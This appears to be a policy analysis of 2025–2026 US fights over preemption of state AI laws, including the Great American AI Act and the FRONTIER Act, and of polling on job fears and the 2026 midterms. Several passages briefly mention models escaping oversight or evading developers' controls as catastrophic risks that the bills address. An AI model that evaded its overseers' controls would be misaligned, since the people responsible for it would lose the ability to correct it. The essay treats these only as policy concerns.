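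The committees also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. They accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Novelists make a similar complaint about American developers' use of books. If Congress funds the effort, creators could ask it to require licensed training data. Catastrophic-risk advocates could ask for safety tests before release, since nobody could recall the models afterward. One bill could include both conditions, but neither group is known to have asked for them.

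## Whether the alliance holds when a federal bill would override state laws

Creators and catastrophic-risk advocates have made few joint demands about open-weight models. They have found it much easier to join unions in opposing preemption, because one federal law could override the state laws each group has won. An actor who has never heard of California's frontier safety law still wants to keep the state's law on digital replicas, and defeating a preemption bill in Congress would protect both.

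Blocking a bill also takes less agreement than writing one, because groups that oppose a bill can each give a senator a different reason and don't have to decide whose demand comes first. Their resistance to preemption is therefore rather weak evidence of a lasting alliance. A better test is a federal bill that offers one group something it wants at the others' expense. Two members of the House published a draft of such a bill in June 2026.

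### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The next day, more than 30 music, theater and writing groups, including SAG-AFTRA, asked Senate leaders to reconsider. In the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), they warned that without state disclosure laws, creators might never be able to prove that a company had trained on their work. They added that Congress usually sets a baseline of federal protection before it overrides state rules, and that this bill set none. This left open whether they would accept preemption in a bill that included federal protections.

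The AFL-CIO and 29 other unions wrote to senators on June 18, according to *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, a press release from the federation's transportation department (TTD). Three more unions signed the final version of the letter, in which the AFL-CIO (2025) and its partners described nurses whose patient assignments came from secret algorithms and warehouse workers whose employers monitored them in bathrooms. They argued that nobody could predict what AI would be able to do in ten years, but they didn't mention engineered pathogens or loss of human control.

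The electricians, the Iron Workers and the Boilermakers all signed in opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws. The Boilermakers later campaigned for the permitting law that makes data centers easier to build, so preemption is one of the few AI issues on which the building trades and the teachers' federation have taken the same side, and opposing it didn't eliminate any construction jobs.

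Groups concerned with catastrophic risk separately made a similar case. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies for AI rules, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that states had to be able to respond to new problems over the next decade, and gave "workforce concerns" as his first example.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the Senate effort for the moratorium, tried to save it by agreeing with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a five-year version that exempted some laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Performers might then have kept their replica laws while states lost their power over frontier developers. But Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying the provision could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," as Axios (2025) reported. She then backed an amendment to remove the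 moratorium, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1.

That vote exaggerates the opposition, because once the deal had collapsed, senators who had wanted a moratorium, including Cruz, voted to remove it. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also objected, and their objections probably worried Republican senators more than the AFL-CIO's did. Still, Blackburn was the most important senator in the dispute that week, and her mention of creators suggests that their lobbying had reached her.

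### The defense bill

Republicans tried again that autumn, at President Trump's urging, by adding preemption to the annual defense bill. In a letter to the House on November 20, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO (2025) called it "outrageous" that the industry wanted to reopen the question only months after the Senate's vote. She cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. Shuler was defending state laws on work, but catastrophic-risk advocates also use this argument.

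Republican leaders dropped the block on state AI laws from the defense bill in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that "both sides are kind of dug in," according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The article describes ARI, which has money from donors focused on AI safety, as a dominant group on one side of a $150 million lobbying fight. Unions therefore had a well-funded group on their side, whether or not they coordinated with it.

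Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. An order can't repeal state laws, so the White House still needed Congress to act. In March 2026 it published a legislative framework that would bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon," according to Biometric Update. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection.

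SAG-AFTRA had signed both 2025 letters against preemption, yet it backed this framework because of its protections for creative work. The statement Fox News quoted did not endorse the limits on states, but the union evidently didn't object to preemption enough to withhold its support. The 2025 version of the union's own NO FAKES Act would also have overridden many future state laws on replicas, so SAG-AFTRA can accept preemption when performers get a federal right in exchange.

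### What 40 organizations agreed on

The joint letter of spring 2026 was the first of these appeals signed by all three groups. The Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation* lists the signatories, which include the AFL-CIO, six other large unions, voice actors, the western screenwriters' guild, Encode and ARI. SAG-AFTRA and the building trades unions did not sign, though both are represented in the AFL-CIO.

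The signatories asked for a federal "floor" that states could exceed. They also praised members who had introduced bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor-market data, and accused the Trump administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs."

The letter leaves out catastrophic risk. It contains no request for safety tests and no mention of biological weapons or frontier developers. The closest it comes is a sentence citing polling in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans want to keep existing rules for AI security.

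Encode and ARI still had a good reason to sign, because a federal floor would not override the state frontier safety laws that Encode had helped pass. But the unions didn't have to endorse anything on frontier AI to get the two groups' signatures, so the letter is better evidence that safety groups will support workers' demands than that unions will support safety groups' demands.

### The Great American AI Act

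On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered catastrophic-risk advocates much more than Congress had offered before. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight. They would also have to report serious incidents and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

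Under the bill, licensed outside auditors would check each large developer twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Workers would get better federal data on AI's effects on employment and more disclosure when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs.

In exchange, states would be unable for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Trahan's office said this would override AB 2013, California's law on training-data disclosure. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

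The draft was meant to leave states in charge of how people use AI. ARI argued in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that this division wouldn't work because only the developer can retrain a model, so a state that wants to stop a model from underpaying workers or copying a singer has to regulate development.

ARI had a point but overstated it. A company can add a filter to a finished model, as OpenAI did when it let rights holders keep their characters out of Sora 2. California's replica laws bind studios and anyone who distributes a fake performance, and its No Robo Bosses Act, then a bill, binds employers. All of these parties can comply without changing how a model is trained. The laws that unions and actors had worked hardest for would therefore probably have survived, while writers and illustrators would have lost AB 2013.

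Courts might have read the draft more broadly than its sponsors intended, though. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compares the draft with a federal slaughterhouse law that, the Supreme Court ruled, overrode a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. The ban, though written as a rule about sales, worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state law against selling a chatbot that encourages self-harm might be overridden if a company could obey it only by retraining the chatbot.

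### Who said no, and why

Randi Weingarten of the teachers' federation and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union said "Hard no" to the draft Great American AI Act. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they called it a giveaway to "a handful of trillion-dollar companies" and said they were echoing the AFL-CIO. Two weeks later, SEIU and more than 130 other groups asked congressional leaders to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

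Safety advocates were more tempted by the federal bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026) that going without independent auditors would be riskier than relying on them, but he wanted states to keep leading on AI protections.

| Who responded | The rules for frontier developers | Preemption | Overall position |
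|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' federation and flight attendants (AFT) | No comment on the audits | Blocks responsible state laws | "Hard no" |
| SEIU, with more than 130 groups (Demand Progress) | No comment in the announcement | Would freeze states' work for three years | Reject |
| Main creators' organizations | No known response | Writers and illustrators would lose AB 2013 | Not known |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | No substantive requirements for model safety | "A generational mistake" | Against |
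| Alliance for Secure AI (Roll Call) | Welcomed the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control | Protects too little to justify it | Falls short |
| Charlie Bullock, Institute for Law & AI (Bullock) | The best federal framework so far | Much too broad | Against unless narrowed |

The unions probably refused because the labor-market data the draft offered them, which the 40 organizations had praised that spring, was too little in return for giving up three years of state lawmaking. Weingarten's silence about the audits is more surprising, because she had endorsed independent oversight of AI in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. She may have thought the audits too weak, or less important than the laws the draft would block.

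Safety advocates had more to lose by refusing a federal law that would override state ones. Bullock, who calls himself "an AI safety guy," explains that a federal law could do things states can't. Illinois requires audits but lets developers choose and pay their auditors, who may then compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards. California makes developers publish safety plans, but Elon Musk's xAI complied by publishing a bare outline, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

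Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good. It would have prevented the stricter state laws that he expected from 2027 to 2029, as the risks became harder to deny. He also saw no clear penalty for a developer that hired an auditor and then ignored the advice.

Safety advocates had the chance to settle first, and the best-known groups turned it down, which is some evidence that the alliance can survive a tempting offer. The usual worry is that unions will settle without the safety rules. But refusing wasn't much of a sacrifice for the safety groups, because the draft would have displaced their own state laws. Bullock predicted that most of the safety community would support the draft or stay neutral if it overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk.

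### A narrower bill

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. The bill would apply only to the most advanced models and set a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk. It would also let the government halt a model's deployment.

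ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the improvements but not the bill as written. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he objected that state laws would lose force immediately, while the new auditing market would take years to set up. Preemption would have expired after three years under the earlier draft, but it had no end date in this one. A developer would also be the first to decide whether a dangerous model was worth releasing.

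The FRONTIER Act is a harder test for the alliance than the draft was. If it preempts only state laws on catastrophic risk, creators would keep AB 2013 and unions would keep their workplace laws, so neither would lose much. Carson warned that loose wording might also affect laws that protect patients and consumers, which would give other groups a reason to stay involved. It isn't clear whether any major union or creators' organization has campaigned against the bill. If they have not, their earlier opposition to preemption was mostly about their own laws.

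### The Senate talks

By September, a separate Senate bill looked more likely to pass. Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating its text after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI might kill everyone. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported that, according to sources, no other AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027.

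*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the bill's terms, since the negotiators published no text. The bill would override state AI laws and require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, though the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts, and the negotiators were still arguing over who should run the tests.

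None of the reported terms dealt with jobs, copyright or digital replicas. Performers had an ally in the talks in Klobuchar, who has sponsored the NO FAKES Act, but unions' best hope was probably Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. She had worked with Blackburn to remove the 2025 moratorium. In March 2026 she said she wanted a federal standard that was "respectful of people's work" (AI & Tech Brief, *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026). On September 9 she publicly raised concerns about the Senate talks (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

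A catastrophic-risk advocate might reasonably accept this bill even if it blocked some state laws, because no state can stop a dangerous model's release nationwide. A federal power to do so would be a much better offer than the audits in the June draft. Whether accepting it would betray the advocate's allies depends on which state laws the bill overrides, and the negotiators hadn't made that public.

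### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

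*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) notes that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, and that a federal judge would make the final decision to halt a model. Democrats in Congress were already divided over overriding state laws.

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, and could prevent Congress from passing stronger rules later. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended the policies as sensible but admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

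The backlash is good evidence that safety advocates will oppose a company many of them had considered an ally. They opposed Anthropic even though it had given $40 million to a group that backs candidates who favor stricter rules. The backlash is much weaker evidence about the alliance, because the advocates were again defending their own cause. No major union or creators' organization is known to have joined the protest.

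Creators might have had a reason to object, because the bill could have overridden AB 2013 if "disclosure" covered training data as well as safety plans. Anthropic had just paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had pirated their books. If Anthropic's new wording clearly exempts AB 2013, creators will have less reason to object, and safety advocates may have to fight the rest of the bill without them.

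On December 7, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the legislative text and that his team had done more than it was meant to. He had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

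## Whether fear of job loss becomes support for frontier safety rules

People who want a broad coalition expect voters' fear of losing their jobs to push Congress to pass frontier safety bills. For that to happen, a worried worker would have to want the government to regulate AI, want rules for frontier developers in particular, care about those rules more than most other issues, and then vote based on them.

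Most Americans expect AI to cost jobs, and most want the government to do something about AI. There is much less evidence that fear of job loss leads people to support frontier safety rules, and experiments suggest that making people more afraid of automation does little to change the policies they want.

### Worry about jobs and support for some regulation

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in March, found that seven in ten people thought AI would cut jobs, and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic. A May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov also found that a majority expected job losses, but younger people were slightly less likely than older people to expect them.

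Those questions were about the whole country. When Jacobs asked people about their own jobs, the workers who felt most threatened tended to be in occupations that early evidence suggests AI could automate, so their fear seems fairly realistic. But workers who cared most about status worried a lot about their own jobs and less about AI's effects on society. People who fear for their jobs but don't see AI as a problem for the country may be more interested in changing careers than in new laws.

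Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent said so in February and only 2 percent said "too slowly." YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent agreed, as did 54 percent of Republicans. None of these pollsters campaigns on AI, so their similar results are good evidence.

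In the same AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If both figures are 80 percent, at least 60 percent of adults hold both views, so a coalition that asked for both would be appealing mostly to the same people.

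But "human control" could mean a manager who reviews every firing or a treaty that prevents superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job loss, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the highway day and night. A law requiring a driver in every truck would address that fear without requiring anyone to test a frontier model.

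People also disagree about who should regulate AI. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025, 28 percent chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

### How much the wording adds

The highest reported support for specific safety rules comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for those rules. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The institute weighted the sample to match the 2024 electorate, so the sampling looks reasonable, but the wording of the questions is a bigger concern.

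Respondents chose between two visions of AI. In one, AI served people without replacing them, humans stayed in charge, and society protected children, relationships and privacy, prevented the concentration of power and held companies accountable. In the other, progress was fast, there were no heavy rules, and markets decided what worked. Respondents preferred the first by 80 percent to 10. A parent who cared only about chatbots and children, or a worker who cared only about being replaced, would have had to choose the first, so the result can't show how many people wanted rules for frontier developers.

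The institute also asked people whether they agreed with particular proposals. 69 percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, while 9 percent disagreed. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, especially on subjects they haven't thought about much, and this statement didn't mention any downside. If an AI company asked whether the government should ban research that might cure cancer until scientists reach a consensus, the result would probably be very different.

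Sponsors also influence results by choosing which questions to ask and which findings to publicize, and a campaign has little reason to announce that the public is lukewarm. The institute published its full results, though, which makes this less of a problem.

We can check the general finding against polls that mentioned a cost:

| Poll | Sponsor | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
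| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | An advocacy group | A list of protections, or fast progress with few rules | 80 to 10 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Gallup and a think tank focused on competition with China | Rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or the fastest development possible | 80 to 9 |
| Fox News, 2025 | A news organization | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 to 20 |

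Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO cited the Gallup poll in her letter to Congress. That poll and the Fox poll both gave people a reason to choose speed, but about 80 percent still chose caution. So the institute's wording didn't create the general preference for caution. The institute's figures for particular rules are less certain, because nobody in these polls had to weigh a ban on superintelligence or an audit against anything else.

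Officials gave similar answers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that 72 percent supported regulation to make sure that deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair. But a rule for "deployed" systems might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Seventy-six percent supported retraining for people whose jobs were at risk, while 58 percent opposed a universal basic income.

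### Why high support doesn't show that fear caused it

Even from an accurate figure for support, we couldn't tell whether fear of job loss produced it. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people are worried about their jobs and 300 aren't, and that 75 percent of each group wants developers to test frontier models. An advocate could truthfully say that three-quarters of the public wants testing and that most of those supporters, 525 of 750, fear for their jobs. But the worried people are no more likely than the others to want testing, so a campaign that worried another 100 people would probably win no new supporters.

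The total would also be 750 if 80 percent of the worried people and about 63 percent of the others wanted testing. If worry caused that whole difference, making another 100 people worry would add about 17 supporters. But worry might have caused none of it. People who distrust technology companies may both expect layoffs and want testing, and they would still want testing if their jobs were safe.

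A pollster could distinguish these two cases by reporting support separately for worried and unworried people. The Future of Life Institute's summary breaks results down by how people voted in 2024, but not by whether they feared for their jobs.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 14,239 observations, found that people's views on how risky AI is predicted their preferences on regulation, but having a manual job didn't. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some advanced systems, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Distrust of AI companies could therefore explain part of the link between fear and support. "Risk" in these studies also covers much more than unemployment.

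### What people want after learning about automation

Researchers can test the effects of fear by telling randomly chosen people about automation and comparing their views with everyone else's. In most of these experiments, people believed the information but didn't change their minds about policy.

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, ran three experiments on American workers for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). Reading about automation convinced the workers that it threatened American jobs, but didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade, or make them more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology.

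Zhang and Anil Menon later tested forecasts closer to current warnings about AI. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they told some of their 2,440 American participants that AI would transform work by 2026, and others that this would happen by 2030 or 2060. People who read the earlier dates became slightly more worried about losing jobs to automation, but their support for retraining or a basic income hardly changed. This suggests that a more alarming forecast may not be enough to build support for policy.

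*The Impact of Fear of Automation*, by Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh, surveyed American workers and found that those who feared automation more were also more interested in joining a union and more supportive of taxes and government payments. But when Golin and Rauh told people about the chance of job loss, the effect on their views about taxes and payments depended on how afraid they had been beforehand.

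Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik's *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants read about a company cutting jobs because of new technology, weaker demand, bad management or a move abroad. Layoffs made people want the government to act, mostly by restricting trade, and this demand was strongest when the work had gone overseas. Only bad management made them want more generous payments to workers. Whom people blame seems to matter, which gives some support to McCoy's strategy of blaming billionaires. But blame led people to want compensation here, and the options didn't include safety rules for a new technology.

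The most encouraging study for the alliance comes from Spain. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Aina Gallego and colleagues found little evidence that workers who worried about technology wanted more compensation. Instead, these workers preferred policies that would slow technological change. The results differ from Zhang's, which could reflect the country, the workers or the policies on offer. But the evidence linking worry to support for a slowdown was mostly correlational, and the workers wanted to slow change in their workplaces, which would not necessarily delay the development of new AI models.

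None of these experiments included questions about testing frontier models, auditing their developers or reporting incidents. Hoes and Gilardi came closest to testing a link between the two kinds of concern, but they tested whether reading about catastrophe reduces worry about present harms. Researchers could run a direct test cheaply by showing half of a sample an article about AI layoffs, then making everyone choose between retraining money, limits on AI at work and safety tests for frontier models. Until then, the most reasonable guess is that fear of layoffs has a small effect on support for frontier safety rules and makes people want help with work first.

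### How people rank AI against other issues

Extinction ranked last among worries about AI in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 poll. Transformer notes that job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance all ranked fairly high. Extinction's low rank matters a lot for frontier safety rules, because a politician can safely disappoint voters on a policy that most of them support but few care about. The foundation later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

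This is consistent with the AP-NORC poll, in which about 8 in 10 people called human control very important. AP-NORC asked about each goal separately, so a respondent could call all of them very important, whereas a ranking requires putting one last. Rankings are therefore better for judging what people would give up, although ratings are a good guide to what they would accept.

Job loss isn't always people's main concern about AI. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29 percent said higher electricity costs concerned them most as AI improves, 24 percent said blackouts, and 21 percent said job loss. An alliance that starts with the most common concern might therefore campaign on electricity costs rather than jobs.

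### The November 2026 midterms

The midterms are better evidence than a poll in one respect, because voting takes some effort and has consequences. But a vote for Congress combines every issue. WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports an AP survey of about 80,000 voters. Most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and about 4 in 10 said they were voting partly to oppose President Trump.

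How much AI appeared to matter to voters depends heavily on the question they were asked. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers had been a major or even crucial consideration when they chose a congressional candidate. But about 90 percent said the same of government corruption, and nearly as many said it of the cost of living. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI was the main reason for just 1 percent of votes, the lowest share of any option he offered. Even so, AI companies were among the industries his respondents wanted Democrats to crack down on, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

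The polling firm TrueDot tested the effect of wording in a survey of 1,952 registered voters. It asked half of them how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Thirty-three percent of everyone in that half reported an influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably like data centers to seem unimportant, but TrueDot assigned people to the two versions at random, so the 24-point gap is good evidence that the wording changed the answers.

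On the other side, the advocacy group Climate Power said its own exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). We can't infer from that advantage whether anyone switched parties because of the issue.

Many people who opposed data centers didn't vote on that issue. About 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, yet most of them still voted for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports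 that Democrats who ran ads about data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that the issue no longer distinguished candidates because those in both parties had turned against data centers. That is plausible, and Democrats may also have run these ads mostly in difficult districts.

The local ballot measures are much clearer because each was about one subject. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters passed 27 restrictive measures, including 5 complete bans, 12 partial bans and 3 six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures that favored data centers. Lundry, who counted 47 measures, found that the restrictive side won 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes.

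That is a small, nonrandom part of the national electorate, because places vote on data centers when a developer wants to build one there or residents have organized against one. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, residents collected signatures to overturn four rezonings that the city council had approved.

The votes also don't show why people opposed the projects. In TrueDot's survey, 23 percent of voters named electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, compared with 15 percent for harms from AI, 15 percent for strain on the power grid and 13 percent for water use. In the Politico poll, support for a nearby data center fell from 37 percent to 12 percent if it would add $50 to monthly energy bills. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over pollution.

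A Stockton University poll found that New Jersey voters were more likely to oppose data centers closer to home. They split evenly at 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. Concern about frontier AI can't explain that increase, because someone worried that data centers might help a company build superintelligence would have reason to oppose them anywhere. Some of the people who opposed data centers at all three levels may still have had that concern.

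Fear of job loss did come up in the campaign. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic candidates, told a Newsweek panel that young union members in Michigan feared spending years and going into debt to train for work that AI would then take. Buchanan heard focus groups complain that "nobody actually works" in data centers, which is also a complaint about jobs, though people might say the same of an ordinary warehouse run by robots.

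When the moderator asked how policymakers could respond to workers' fears, Mamo admitted that there weren't yet robust answers. He suggested training and possibly rules on AI-related layoffs. Another panelist, Nick Penniman of the political reform group Issue One, called for a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before their release.

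## What the association does to each side's reputation

An AI researcher who warns about engineered pathogens may lose some listeners by appearing with a union leader, and the union leader may lose some by appearing with a billionaire-funded nonprofit. Each could also reach people who would have ignored the other. Pollsters rarely ask who should argue for AI rules. Most of the evidence on these effects is indirect, because nobody seems to have tested whether people think better or worse of an AI safety group when they learn about its union allies.

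### What advocates could lose

Leicht's fear that a popular movement would cost experts their credibility assumes that they have some to lose, and surveys suggest they do. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody, but the trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits. (The institute is a nonprofit itself, so this was a welcome result.)

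*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which used a national panel from 2023 to 2025, found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. But these views were less political than views of climate scientists. Catastrophic-risk advocates also worry about unintended consequences, so the distrust may not hurt them much. They have more to lose if people start to associate AI experts with political parties.

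*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, predicts that if one party adopts AI safety, the other will turn against it, as happened with climate policy. An alliance with unions could encourage this split, since most big American unions support Democrats.

AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue, and Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. Conservative groups have formed their own AI alliance to "prioritize the interests of children, workers, and creators," according to Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risks "dangerous and frightening." The Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies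 of a "blind race to build a death machine first," according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

An organization can still become partisan even if the issue does not, as the Guardrails Alliance more or less has. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, says that money from rival camps has polarized the field. Policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resist it, she said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. She thinks this undermines work on civil rights, so groups that campaign on present harms may be harmed by a dispute they didn't start.

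Advocates who join unions in attacking AI companies might also lose access to those companies, though there is no documented case of this. Warning about extinction evidently doesn't make people lose access. OpenAI put Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has long thought an AI takeover fairly likely, on the board of its nonprofit foundation, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed a letter in July 2026 urging the government to regulate the technology, KEYT reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many advocates are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt them much. If he is right, these advocates might benefit from losing some access.

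Allies' claims are a more immediate problem. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, accuses an "anti-AI coalition" of surveying the public to find what will turn people against AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to one-sided campaigns about data centers, whose environmental impact he thinks the public greatly overestimates.

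Advocates test which AI harms make people most willing to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test on 1,063 people in which jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them and extinction had the least. The Social Change Lab ran a trial with 3,467 British adults and scored each harm by how willing people were to act on it. Environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14.

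Starting with a concern that listeners share is honest as long as the speaker shares it too. A safety researcher who privately doubts that data centers do much environmental damage, but says they do because the message tests well, would deserve Ng's criticism. If someone caught her, she would also lose more than her allies would, because people listen to her mainly for her accuracy. She could support her allies' demand for local control over data centers without repeating every claim they make about them.

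### Can AI be both worthless and dangerous?

Many creators describe AI as worthless imitation. In 2023 the songwriter Nick Cave called lyrics ChatGPT wrote in his style "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human." SAG-AFTRA said that the synthetic actor Tilly Norwood had no emotion and that audiences weren't interested in computer-generated performances. But catastrophic-risk advocates say that AI may soon be too capable for anyone to control. Someone who hears both claims at the same rally could reasonably conclude that one side is wrong.

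AI companies have the same difficulty. Axios describes AI as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory." The average manager uses it to search and write emails, while an Anthropic employee spends all day with rapidly improving models, some of them unreleased. Unions and actors don't sell AI, so their warnings can't be dismissed as marketing, but they still have to explain how a technology that writes bad songs could threaten humanity.

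It depends on what they mean by "worthless":

| What a creator might mean | Compatible with fear of superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| AI art has no value because nobody meant anything by it | Yes. A system can lack feelings and still be very capable |
| AI's work is poor, but employers buy it because it is cheap | Yes. AI may be poor at scripts and good at finding security holes |
| AI can only recombine what people have already made | Only if recombination is enough to do dangerous things |
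| AI is a bubble that will soon burst | Hardly. If progress is about to stop, a ban is a waste of effort |

Advocates shouldn't agree that AI is useless just to please an ally, because that claim is false. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, and Airbnb's models handle tens of thousands of conversations a day.

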